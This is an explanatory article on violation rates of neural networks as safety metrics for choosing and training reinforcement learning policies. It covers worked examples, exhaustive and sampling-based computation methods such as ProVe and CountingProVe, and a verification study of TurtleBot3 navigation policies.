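# Violation rates of neural networks as safety metrics for choosing and training reinforcement learning policies

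## What is a violation rate, and why was it proposed for reinforcement learning?

A violation rate is the share of inputs in a given set on which a neural network breaks a given safety rule. For example, if a robot's rule is "when an obstacle is close ahead, do not go forward", its violation rate is the fraction of all situations with an obstacle close ahead in which its network outputs "forward". *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020) proposed the measure, and most later work on it comes from the same University of Verona group and its co-authors.

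### Policies, rewards and costs

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The policy is the function that maps the agent's observations to actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, which consists of layers of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear step between them. Training adjusts the weights to raise the expected discounted return, E[Σ γ^t r_t], where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A rollout is a single run of the policy from a starting state to the end of the episode.

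Reward measures success at the task, which need not include safety. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) trained a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3, to reach a target without a map. Its network has 13 inputs: 11 laser distance readings, plus the distance and heading of the target. The robot earns 1 for reaching the target, and at every other step it earns the distance it has moved closer to the target minus a small constant. This reward doesn't depend on obstacles. In some of the simulated rooms, the robot can drive through obstacles and can earn more by doing so.

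Researchers therefore often add a separate signal, an indicator cost, which is positive when an unsafe event such as a collision occurs and zero otherwise. Corsi's doctoral thesis, *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), sums a cost of this kind over an episode and divides by the number of steps to estimate how often the running policy breaks a requirement. This rollout failure rate depends on where the robot goes. A robot that meets no obstacles during its test runs scores zero, even if its network would have driven it into one.

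### Properties and verifiers

The violation rate is computed from the network itself rather than from a run. It requires a property, which is a safety rule with two parts. The precondition is the set of inputs to which the rule applies, usually a box defined by an interval for each input variable. The postcondition is the condition the output must satisfy for every input in that set.

A policy's postcondition has to compare outputs with one another, because a typical policy network produces one score per action and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Earlier verification work mostly checked whether a single output stays inside a fixed interval, which suits a limit on a motor's speed. But the range of the "forward" score doesn't determine whether the agent goes forward if the ranges of "left" and "right" overlap with it. Corsi and colleagues therefore rewrote the postcondition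 as an ordering between scores. "Do not go forward" means that the score for forward must be lower than the score for at least one other action.

Marchesini and colleagues encode the rule so that the action must not be forward when the middle laser reading lies in [0, 0.05], the other ten readings take any value in [0, 1], and the two target inputs take any value in [−1, 1]. On the sensor's rescaled range, 0.05 is the distance the robot needs to turn away at top speed. Since the precondition restricts only one of the 13 inputs, the box of inputs it covers fills 5% of the whole input space. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) gives a much tighter version of the rule for a robot with five laser readings. It confines every reading to an interval of width 0.05, so the box fills about one three-millionth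 of the space. Broad common-sense rules over large boxes are called behavioral properties, a term from *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2021).

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and returns a yes-or-no answer, the verification verdict, on whether the property holds. A property holds if no input in the precondition breaks the postcondition. Otherwise it is violated, and the verifier can usually supply one offending input as a counterexample. Testing cannot establish that a property holds, because a box of real numbers contains infinitely many inputs. The words "holds" and "violated" are clearer than the label SAT, which has opposite meanings in two of the original papers. In the 2021 paper by Corsi and colleagues, SAT means that the property holds. In *The #DNN-Verification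 Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), the verifier searches for an input that satisfies the negated rule, so SAT means that it found a violation.

### Two definitions of the same ratio

The 2021 paper by Corsi and colleagues defines the violation rate by volume. Let X be the precondition, and let X_bad be the part of X on which the network's output fails the postcondition. Then

violation rate = |X_bad| / |X|,

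where the bars denote size: length for one input, area for two, volume for three or more. The safe rate replaces X_bad with X_safe, the part of X on which the postcondition holds. When a method decides every input, the two rates add up to one. If some of the box remains undecided, they add up to less, so a safe rate of 90% does not by itself imply a violation rate of 10%.

Marzari and colleagues lay a grid, as fine as the machine's number format if necessary, over the precondition and define the violation rate as the fraction of grid points that violate the rule. Their example is a tiny network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, whose output should never be negative. At a resolution of two decimal places there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 inputs, of which 8,951 give a negative output, so the violation rate is 87.7%. The safe rate is the fraction of grid points that satisfy the rule.

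Under either definition, the rate is the probability that an input drawn uniformly at random from the precondition breaks the rule. A robot in operation does not encounter inputs uniformly, and Corsi and colleagues warned in 2020 that the rates do not measure the probability of a violation in use.

### Two policies that both fail

For example, suppose a robot has an obstacle ahead and its network takes two inputs, d and g. The first, d, is the distance to the obstacle, rescaled within the danger zone so that 0 is contact and 1 is the zone's outer edge. The second, g, is how directly the goal lies ahead, from 0 (off to the side) to 1 (straight ahead). The precondition is every pair (d, g) with both values between 0 and 1, a square of area 1, and the postcondition is "do not go forward".

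Policy A goes forward when d + g exceeds 1.5. A very small network can do this by giving "forward" the score d + g − 1.5 and "turn left" the score 0. The inputs for which it goes forward form a right triangle in the corner of the square where both d and g are large. The triangle's two shorter sides have length 0.5, so its area is ½ × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Policy B goes forward when g − d exceeds 0.8, which happens only when the obstacle is very near and the goal is almost dead ahead. These inputs form a right triangle whose two shorter sides have length 0.2, so its area is ½ × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02.

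| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes forward when | d + g > 1.5 | g − d > 0.8 |
| Corners of the violating triangle, as (d, g) | (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1), (1, 1) | (0, 0.8), (0, 1), (0.2, 1) |
| Violation rate by area | 12.5% | 2% |
| Violation rate by count, two decimal places | 1,275 of 10,201 (12.50%) | 210 of 10,201 (2.06%) |
| Safe rate by area | 87.5% | 98% |
| One counterexample | d = 0.9, g = 0.9 | d = 0.05, g = 0.95 |
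| Verification verdict | violated | violated |

The count comes close to the area, and the small gap for policy B shrinks as the grid gets finer. A verifier returns "violated" for both policies, with one counterexample each, which doesn't rank them. The violation rate puts B well ahead, with about a sixth of A's violating area. But the rate weighs every point of the square equally, and B's violations are where the obstacle is closest, while A's are towards the outer edge of the danger zone, so B won't necessarily crash less.

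### More than one rule

Most robots have several rules, and papers combine the rules' violation rates in different ways. In 2020 Corsi and colleagues averaged them. If policy A also had a rule about turning left and never broke it, its average rate would be 6.25%, half its rate on the forward rule alone.

Marchesini and colleagues report both an average and a sum of violation rates in the same paper. For networks collected at random points during training, they give a mean violation rate of 76.53% over three rules (forward, left and right). For finished policies, they add the three rates. In rooms with fixed obstacles that the robot can pass through, the total is 1.24 for a policy trained on reward alone and 1.11 for one trained with a penalty for violations. A sum can exceed 1, so it is not a proportion, and readers must divide it by the number of rules before comparing it with another paper's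 average.

An average violation rate also doesn't show which rules a policy breaks. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) trained policies for a step in robot-assisted surgery. The mean violation rate was 3.07% for the policy trained with safety rules and 27% for the one trained without them. They cautioned that breaking some rules does more damage than breaking others, and that a single rule accounted for a large part of the safer policy's violations. A 3% average is more dangerous if the violations are concentrated on the rule that protects the patient than if they are spread evenly over minor rules.

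### Where the idea came from

Researchers measured how often neural networks violate a property, rather than only whether they can, before applying this approach to reinforcement learning policies. Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimated the probability that a network violates a property when its inputs follow a chosen distribution. They argued that for a network that can fail, this probability measures how robust it is, whereas formal verification shows only that the property cannot be verified. The violation rate is this probability when the inputs are distributed uniformly over the precondition.

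Reinforcement learning produces many candidate policies, because the network changes throughout a training run and every random seed starts a different run. Developers commonly choose among the candidates by total reward or by the share of successful episodes. In 2020, Corsi and colleagues objected that policies with similar reward can differ widely in how well they satisfy a safety rule, and that simulation cannot cover a continuous space with many inputs. They proposed the violation rate and the safe rate as further measures for choosing among candidates that look equally good.

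They tested the complaint on CartPole (a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart), navigation with the TurtleBot3, and a robot arm that must not rotate a joint past its limit. For each task, they ran training five times and plotted the safe rate beside the reward or success rate. The safe rate started high in all three tasks. They attributed this to agents that had not yet learned the task and stayed close to where they began. A robot that never moves forward cannot break a rule against moving forward, so the safe rate means little without a measure of success.

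Later in training, the results differed by task. On CartPole the safe rate followed the reward, so the extra measure added little. In navigation it dropped at around epoch 25,000, after many successful epochs, while the success rate still suggested that the task was solved. The paper reports that the network was by then learning shorter paths that ran closer to obstacles. The arm showed a similar pattern. These curves support the claim that reward and rule-keeping can diverge late in training, at least on two of the three tasks. They do not include a count of collisions, so it is unclear how much real danger the drop represented.

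A verifier's verdict would have been a poor substitute because it would be "violated" for nearly every candidate policy. Behavioral properties need large preconditions to cover the many situations a robot may meet, and Corsi and colleagues observed in 2021 that policies rarely satisfy these properties over the whole box of inputs. Corsi adds in his thesis that training by numerical optimization only approximates the best policy, so a policy that is safe on every input is unlikely, and a developer may reasonably look for one that is safe within some tolerance. A verdict does not provide the number needed to state that tolerance.

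Later papers have used the measure under several names. Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call it the violation value and use it to penalize a policy during training. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapt it into an "Adversarial Rate", which they compute region by region to map where a policy goes wrong. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, group it with other methods that look for the whole unsafe region instead of a single counterexample, and list policies with memory among the open challenges. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the rate to such policies, with mean violations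 of about 1% for navigation on a 4 × 4 grid and about 13% on an 8 × 8 grid.

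## How is the rate computed, and how precisely must it be known to rank policies?

Exhaustive methods compute a violation rate by dividing the precondition into boxes and determining whether the network breaks the rule in each one. Sampling draws random inputs from the precondition and measures the fraction on which the network breaks the rule. On networks with five to thirteen inputs, exhaustive methods take minutes to hours, while sampling takes less than a second. But sampling has some error, so whether it is good enough for ranking policies depends on how far apart their rates are.

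### ProVe's algorithm

Corsi and colleagues published an exhaustive method, ProVe (Property Verifier), in the 2021 paper that defines the violation rate by volume. ProVe takes the network, the property and a resolution ε, the smallest step between input values that it distinguishes. It starts with the whole precondition as a single box and repeats four steps.

1. Push the box through the network as intervals. If an input lies between l and u, its product with a positive weight w lies between wl and wu, and for a negative weight the two ends swap. ProVe sums these intervals, adds the constant term and applies the activation function to both ends, layer by layer. The result is one interval per action, which contains every score that the action receives anywhere in the box.
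2. Compare the intervals. For "do not go forward", the rule holds on the whole box if the top of the forward interval is below the bottom of some other action's interval. The rule fails on the whole box if the bottom of the forward interval is above the top of every other interval. Otherwise the box is undecided.
3. Set aside the decided boxes and add the volume of the violating ones to a running total.
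4. Halve each undecided box along one input and return to step 1, until no undecided boxes remain or they have shrunk to the resolution ε.

The violation rate is the running total divided by the volume of the precondition.

Policy A from the previous section, whose violation rate is 12.5%, shows how this converges. On the whole square, its forward score, d + g − 1.5, lies between −1.5 and 0.5. This interval contains 0, the score for "turn left", so the square is undecided. Halving the square along both inputs gives four boxes with sides of 0.5. In three of them d + g never exceeds 1.5, so the rule holds. The fourth, where both inputs are above 0.5, is still undecided. Halving it the same way gives one box where the rule holds, one where it fails and two that are undecided. Now 6.25% of the square is known to violate the rule and 12.5% is undecided, so the rate is known to be between 6.25%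 and 18.75%. Each further round halves the undecided area. After seven rounds in total, the rate is known to be between 12.3% and 12.7%.

For a robot, Corsi and colleagues set ε to the precision of its laser sensor, since the network never receives finer differences. They also wrote the halving step as a matrix multiplication so that a graphics processor (GPU) can handle many boxes at once. They compared ProVe with an earlier verifier, Neurify, on 15 standard rules for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that is the usual benchmark for neural network verifiers. ProVe took 1,163 seconds in total, compared with 25,527 for Neurify. Neurify was faster on several of the easiest rules, where loading data onto the GPU took much of ProVe's time.

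### Why the work grows with the number of inputs

Interval propagation overestimates the range of each score because it treats neurons as independent even when they depend on the same input. Suppose d lies between 0 and 1, one neuron computes 2d, another computes d, and the output is the first minus the second. The output equals d, so its true range is [0, 1], but interval arithmetic subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 2] and gets [−1, 2]. If ProVe first splits the range of d in half, the two halves give [−0.5, 1] and [0, 1.5], which together are closer to the true range. Splitting therefore helps even in boxes that contain no violations, but every split adds computation.

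The number of inputs matters more. In the example of policy A, the boxes that the line d + g = 1.5 crosses stay undecided. With n inputs, the boundary between safe and violating inputs is a surface of n − 1 dimensions. If the boundary depends on every input, each round of halving all the sides multiplies the number of boxes on it by roughly 2^(n−1), which is 2 for two inputs, 16 for five and 4,096 for thirteen. Each round still only halves the undecided share.

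Marzari and colleagues proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that exact counting is #P-complete. This makes it as hard as counting all the ways to satisfy a logical formula, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. A verifier can stop at the first counterexample, but an exact count requires checking every box.

In *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023) give an example of the running time for a network with five inputs. Assuming twelve splits per input and five seconds per box, they get about 28 hours for 5 × 2^12 boxes. The worst case is longer, because the pieces of each input combine with the pieces of all the others, so halving each input twelve times produces up to 2^60 boxes. In practice the method never reaches that number, because it decides most of the volume early, in large boxes.

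The tool ProVe_SLR reduces the overestimation by carrying each neuron's bounds as linear equations in the inputs, so that 2d − d remains d. It also processes a whole level of the splitting tree at once on a GPU. On three ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, it found the exact rate in 4.6 to 12.4 hours. A 13-input navigation network took 5 hours and 41 minutes. A simple exact counter without these improvements didn't finish any of these networks within 24 hours. ProVe_SLR spent much of its time writing partial results to disk because they didn't fit in memory.

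### Sampling and its error

Because the violation rate is a probability, random draws can estimate it. One draws n inputs uniformly from the precondition, runs the network on each and divides the number of violations by n. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the estimate is off by t or more:

P(|estimate − rate| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

An error of at most 0.5 percentage points with 99% confidence corresponds to t = 0.005 and a right-hand side of 0.01. This gives n = ln(200) / (2 × 0.005²), or about 106,000 samples. The formula doesn't include the number of inputs to the network, so a policy with a hundred inputs needs as many samples as a policy with two.

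The inequality allows for the worst case, a rate near 50%. The standard error of an estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of samples, so it shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. For a rate of 2%, about 5,200 samples are enough for the same half-point margin.

If none of the n samples breaks the rule, the standard error formula gives zero, even though the true violation rate p may be positive. The chance of seeing no violations is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. The 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n.

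Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli warn against sampling with the example of a small three-input network, where a million samples found no violations but ProVe_SLR found a rate of 0.00012%. The two results are consistent, because the 3/n bound for a million samples is 0.0003%, which is above that rate. At 0.00012%, a million samples contain 1.2 violations on average, and about 30% of the time they contain none. About 2.5 million samples would have found at least one with 95% probability.

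Marchesini and colleagues needed an estimate fast enough to compute during training, so they compared sampling with ProVe. The table breaks down the 76.53% average from the previous section, which covers ten partly trained navigation networks and three rules.

| | ProVe | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not go forward | 81.48% | 81.0% | 81.1% | 81.17% |
| Do not turn left | 73.9% | 73.5% | 73.63% | 73.65% |
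| Do not turn right | 74.2% | 73.6% | 73.67% | 73.68% |
| Mean violation rate | 76.53% | 76.00% | 76.13% | 76.17% |
| Mean time | about 157 s | 0.053 s | 0.056 s | 0.060 s |

With 100 samples, the mean rate is 0.53 points from ProVe's and the computation is about 3,000 times faster. But averaging over ten networks and three rules hides most of the sampling error. A single 100-sample estimate of a rate near 76% has a standard error of about 4.3 points. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 6 points, so a 5-point gap is weak evidence of which policy has the lower rate. Using 10,000 samples cuts the standard error of a single estimate to 0.43 points and takes only a few thousandths of a second longer, so there is no reason to use 100 for ranking.

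In the table, the mean at 10,000 samples is still 0.36 points below ProVe's rate. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this gap, because the mean's standard error should be about 0.08 points if the 30 estimates behind it are independent. The two methods may treat ties between scores or the smallest boxes differently. The gap is too small to matter for most rankings, but it suggests that one shouldn't compare a sampled rate for one policy with a ProVe rate for another when the two are close.

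ProVe's 157 seconds is also fast for an exhaustive method. ProVe_SLR took more than five hours on its 13-input navigation network, which had a different architecture and property. Run times for exhaustive methods depend heavily on the network, the box and the resolution, and are hard to predict.

### What CountingProVe and ε-ProVe guarantee

CountingProVe and ε-ProVe fall between sampling and exact counting. CountingProVe, from *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, repeatedly splits the precondition so that sampled violations divide about evenly, and keeps one side at random. When the remaining box is small enough, it counts the violations there exactly, scales the count up to the whole precondition, and multiplies it by 2^(−β) to reduce it slightly. It does this t times and keeps the lowest result. On average, each result is 2^(−β) times the true rate. By Markov's inequality, a single result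 is too high with probability below 2^(−β), and all t of them are too high with probability below 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, the lowest result is therefore a correct lower bound with probability above 99%. Running the same procedure on the safe rate gives an upper bound. The guarantee does not cover how tight the bounds are.

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) introduced ε-ProVe, which replaces ProVe's interval propagation with samples. It draws 3,500 inputs from each box, marks the box as safe if all of them satisfy the rule or as violating if all of them break it, and otherwise splits the box. With these settings, there is a 99.9% chance that every box marked as safe contains at most 0.5% violating inputs. The paper also guarantees that the safe boxes cover at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of the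 true safe region, where d is the number of inputs and k measures how large the safe regions are relative to the resolution. With k = 10 and five inputs, this bound is only about a third. Results in practice are much better. On two-input networks with known rates, the method's safe rate was within 2% of the exact one.

### Ranking the ACAS Xu networks

CountingProVe's published results provide a direct test of ranking. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues ran CountingProVe on ACAS Xu networks with a standard rule that the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the highest of the five scores if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The main results list five networks.

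| Network | 99% interval for the violation rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.45–5.01% | 246 min |
| 2.3 | 1.23–4.21% | 241 min |
| 2.4 | 0.74–3.43% | 243 min |
| 2.5 | 1.67–4.10% | 240 min |
| 2.7 | 2.35–5.22% | 240 min |

Every interval contains the range from 2.35% to 3.43%, so all five networks could have the same rate, and the intervals don't rank any pair. The paper's appendix has intervals for 34 networks, and these also share a range, from 2.35% to 2.50%. About 137 hours of computing was therefore not enough to rank any of the 561 possible pairs. The networks may well have different rates, but these intervals are too wide to show it.

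Plain sampling does better on the same problem. As a comparison for ε-ProVe, Marzari and colleagues drew a million samples for network 2.1 in 0.6 seconds and found a safe rate of 99.25%, or a violation rate of 0.75%. By Hoeffding's inequality, the 99% interval is about 0.59% to 0.91%. That is about a fourteenth as wide as CountingProVe's interval, which took more than four hours to produce on a different computer. Both intervals have a probabilistic guarantee at the same confidence level, so CountingProVe's extra computation gives no advantage here.

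CountingProVe doesn't help with very small rates either. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues also tested it on a rule that all 45 ACAS Xu networks satisfy, so the true violation rate is zero. For the five networks they report, the upper ends of the intervals were between 2.26% and 2.88%. They are this high because the method deliberately reduces its estimates of the safe rate. With β = 0.02, each estimate is on average 98.6% of the true safe rate, and the method keeps the lowest of 350 estimates. For a network that never breaks the rule, the upper end will therefore typically be at least 1.4%. A smaller β would tighten the interval but would need more repetitions for the same confidence.

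### Faster exhaustive tools

Newer exhaustive methods are fast enough to rank some of these networks with certainty. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) presents ProbabilityBounds, which splits boxes as ProVe does but maintains valid lower and upper bounds on the rate throughout. The lower bound is the volume known to violate the rule, and the upper bound is one minus the volume known to be safe. The method processes the largest undecided boxes first because deciding those tightens the bounds the most. A user can stop it once the bounds are tight enough. The table compares it with the other methods on the three ACAS Xu networks for which ProVe_SLR found exact rates.

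| Method | Network 4.3 | Network 4.9 | Network 5.8 | Time per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProVe_SLR, exact rate | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% | 4.6–12.4 hours |
| CountingProVe, 99% interval | 1.30–3.61% | 0.10–2.61% | 1.96–4.65% | about 4 hours |
| ε-ProVe, 99.9% upper bound | 3.61% | 0.73% | 4.52% | 20–65 seconds |
| ProbabilityBounds, guaranteed bounds | 0.61–2.26% | 0.00–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% | 1 minute |
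| ProbabilityBounds, guaranteed bounds | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% | 1 hour |

After an hour on a desktop computer without a GPU, ProbabilityBounds' bounds no longer overlap, so they rank the three networks correctly, with 4.9 having the lowest violation rate, then 4.3, then 5.8. The bounds are certain apart from floating-point rounding, which the tool doesn't account for. CountingProVe's intervals for the same networks all overlap. Sampling would also find the order with 10,000 samples per network, because the closest two rates are 0.77 percentage points apart, or about four standard errors.

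Other recent tools list the violating regions instead of only measuring them. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) introduced RF-ProVe, which trains a set of randomized decision trees on sampled inputs labelled by whether they break the rule. Each tree divides the precondition into boxes. RF-ProVe takes the boxes that contain only violating samples and tests each one on ln δ / ln R samples, which is about 1,380 for R = 99.5% and δ = 0.1%. If every test sample breaks the rule, then at least a fraction R of the box's volume violates it, with confidence 1 − δ. Otherwise, RF-ProVe discards the box.

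The July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares these tools on four control tasks. Coverage is the share of the violating region that the listed boxes contain, and error is the share of the listed volume that lies outside the violating region. PREMAP builds its regions from linear bounds on the network, so its error is zero.

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.65 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
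| CartPole | 75.5% in 32 s | 76.5% in 2 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
| LunarLander (landing a simulated spacecraft) | 75.1% in 85 s | 76.5% in 12 s | 75.6% in 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin (joining another aircraft in formation) | 78.7% in 656 s | 85.0% in 260 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

The two sampling-based tools are faster than PREMAP on every task, with errors of at most 0.5%, and which of the two is faster depends on the task. An exact method covered all of the VCAS region but took 6,352 seconds. The listed boxes are a poor source for the violation rate because they don't cover the whole violating region. On CartPole, adding up their volumes would understate the rate by about a quarter. A developer who wants both the rate and the locations of the violations should sample for the rate and use a listing tool for the locations.

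### How much precision a ranking needs

The number of samples should depend on the gap between the policies. For two policies with rates near p that differ by Δ, separating them at 99% confidence takes roughly 13p(1 − p)/Δ² samples each. At rates near 2%, a gap of 0.2 points needs about 64,000 samples per policy. Larger gaps need far fewer. For policies A and B, with rates of 12.5% and 2%, 100 samples each would give the right order more than 99 times out of 100. Testing both policies on the same inputs usually reduces the number further, because inputs on which both fail or both succeed cancel out. The reduction can be large if the policies break the rule on mostly the same inputs.

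In comparisons of training methods, the variation between training runs usually matters more than the error in each measurement. For finished policies in rooms with fixed obstacles, Marchesini and colleagues found a violation rate on the forward rule of 25% ± 7 points for training on reward alone and 23% ± 9 points for training with a violation penalty. More training runs could change that comparison, but measuring every network exactly would barely affect it.

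Sampling still isn't enough in some cases. When the rate is one in a billion, finding a single violation with 95% probability takes about 3 billion samples, or roughly half an hour at the speed reported for ACAS Xu network 2.1, and estimating the rate well takes many more. An exhaustive method may do better on a small network, since it can rule out large safe boxes in one step. Proving that the rate is zero also requires a formal method, because the 3/n bound never reaches zero. ε-ProVe can't prove this either, and for two networks on which it found the whole precondition safe, Marzari and colleagues confirmed the result with a separate formal verifier, VeriNet. Repairing or guarding a policy requires a list of the violating regions, which a sampled rate doesn't provide.

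## What does a violation rate add to a verifier's yes-or-no verdict, and what does it lose?

A verdict separates policies that never break a rule from those that break it somewhere. When nearly every candidate breaks the rule, the verdict can't rank them, and a violation rate can. But a rate estimated from samples can't prove that a policy has no violations, and a rate defined on single decisions misses failures that develop over several.

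### 780 policies, two survivors

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, tried to choose a policy using only a verifier's yes-or-no verdicts. Their policies drive a TurtleBot3 robot to a target without a map. Each network has nine inputs, which are seven laser readings spaced 30° apart and the angle and distance of the target. Its three outputs correspond to moving 5 cm forward, turning 30° left and turning 30° right.

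They trained policies with DDQN, which learns a value for each action, Reinforce, which adjusts the policy directly, and PPO, which combines the two and limits how far each update can change the policy. Each algorithm produced 260 policies, five from each of 52 random seeds, taken after different amounts of training. All 780 had a success rate of at least 96% in training, so success rate gave no reason to prefer one over another.

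The team then checked six properties on every policy with Marabou, a complete verifier, which either proves a property or finds a counterexample if given enough time. Under the three collision properties, the robot must not move forward when an obstacle is within 18.5 cm straight ahead, 30° to the left or 30° to the right, provided that its other sensors show room to turn. The other three rule out loops in which the robot turns on the spot forever, either by alternating right and left or by making 12 turns in the same direction. Twelve 30° turns make a full circle, so a deterministic policy then repeats the same turns.

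The table gives the number of policies that violated each property and, for the full circles, the number on which Marabou reached a verdict.

| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Obstacle ahead to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Obstacle ahead to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| At least one of these three | 260 | 256 | 236 |
| Alternating turns | 260 | 145 | 214 |
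| Full circle to the left | 56 of 133 | 5 of 190 | 26 of 224 |
| Full circle to the right | 56 of 117 | 120 of 217 | 30 of 228 |

In total, 752 policies violated at least one collision property and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. The two policies that violated none were both trained with PPO. PPO had the fewest collision violations, but it did worse than Reinforce on alternating turns. Reinforce also had a strong bias, with 120 of its 125 full circles going to the right.

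Marabou hit the 12-hour time limit on 9.6% of the 4,680 queries. All of these were full-circle queries, about 29% of which were left undecided. Amir and colleagues report that DDQN policies circled in 44.8% of cases, Reinforce policies in 30.7% and PPO policies in 12.4%, but these figures leave out the undecided queries. More than half of the DDQN queries were undecided, so DDQN's true figure could be anywhere from 22% to 73%, and it could be the lowest or the highest of the three. PPO's figure would stay below Reinforce's however the undecided queries turned out, but in the extreme case the two would be almost equal, at 23.8% and 24.0%.

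To choose between the two survivors, the team measured "bravery", which depends on the shortest distance to an obstacle straight ahead at which a policy can still choose to move forward. They found this distance by binary search, asking the verifier whether a forward output was possible at a given distance and using each answer to halve the remaining range. With a starting range of 0.18 to 1 metre, about seven queries fix the distance to within a centimetre. One survivor can move forward when the obstacle is slightly more than 0.42 metres away, while the other never moves forward when it is closer than 0.88 metres. The braver policy can take shorter paths, and the cautious one may fail to reach a target close to an obstacle. Yes-or-no verdicts can therefore produce a number too, but this one compares the efficiency of policies that have already passed.

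The team also ran policies on a physical TurtleBot3 and confirmed that the ones they had rejected collided or got stuck in loops. They describe these tests in words and in a short video but don't give the number of runs or collisions, so the tests show that the counterexamples can happen on a real robot, but not how often.

### Ordering the policies that fail

The selection succeeded only because the pool included PPO policies. A developer who had used DDQN alone would have had 260 policies that all broke a collision rule, and no way to tell which came closest to passing.

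Counting the rules that each policy breaks does little to rank the policies. The published totals include 2,340 verdicts on the three collision rules, of which 214 were "holds". The 28 policies that broke no collision rule account for 84 of these, which leaves 130 for the other 752 policies. At most 130 of those 752 kept any collision rule, so at least 622 of the 780 policies broke all three and would tie for last place.

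The count also ignores the share of the precondition on which a policy breaks a rule. Policies A and B from the first section each break one rule, so they tie, although their violation rates are 12.5% and 2%. A policy that breaks two rules on a handful of inputs would rank below one that breaks a single rule on half the inputs. Merging the three collision rules into one can also change the count.

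Reinforce and PPO learn policies that choose actions at random with certain probabilities. Amir and colleagues converted these policies to deterministic ones for the check. They write that, for the original policies, the check can detect that a violation may happen but not how likely it is.

Yes-or-no verdicts also leave many networks tied in aviation. ACAS Xu property φ2 is the "clear of conflict" rule from the previous section. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari and colleagues report that it fails on 34 of the 45 networks. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) gives the same number and adds that no other standard ACAS Xu property fails on as many networks. The verdict ranks the other 11 networks above these 34 but doesn't rank the networks within either group.

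For network 2.7, Marzari and colleagues contrast the single counterexample that a verifier returns with their own lower bound of 2.35% on the violation rate, which they convert into at least 23,547 violating points. That count is 2.35% of a grid of 1,001 by 1,001 points, which would suit a network with two inputs. Network 2.7 has five, so a grid with the same spacing would contain far more violating points. The percentage is the better number to quote because it hardly depends on the grid.

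*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced φ2, reports a slightly different result, with the property failing on 35 of the 36 networks tested. A software error may explain the difference. According to *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), a rounding bug caused the Reluplex verifier to return false counterexamples on two safe ACAS Xu networks. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a "holds" verdict can't be checked this way, so its correctness depends entirely on the verifier's arithmetic.

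### What only a formal check can provide

A verifier can prove that a violation rate is zero, which sampling can't, so Marzari and colleagues say that a "holds" answer needs no further investigation.

A verdict of "holds" applies only to the property exactly as the verifier received it. Amir and colleagues counted a collision violation only if the score for moving forward beat the other scores by a set margin, which was 0.042 for DDQN, 1.904 for Reinforce and 4.821 for PPO. The margins differ because the three algorithms produce scores on different scales. Each is the 75th percentile of the gap between the best and second-best scores in ordinary runs, so in three out of four ordinary decisions the chosen action wins by less than the margin. "Holds" in this study therefore doesn't rule out violations in which moving forward wins narrowly, even though the robot still moves forward in those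 cases. Without the margin, at least as many policies would have failed, possibly including the two that passed.

The study also compared the verifier with a gradient attack, which looks for violations by changing the inputs step by step in the direction that most favours the wrong action. With the same margins, Marabou found 2,126 collision violations and the attack found 1,421, or about two thirds. The attack's misses were uneven:

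| Algorithm | Gradient attack | Marabou | Share found by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 405 | 765 | 53% |
| Reinforce | 671 | 761 | 88% |
| PPO | 345 | 600 | 58% |

The verifier found almost the same number of violations for DDQN and Reinforce, although the attack alone made DDQN look much safer. An incomplete search can therefore produce a misleading ranking as well as a low count.
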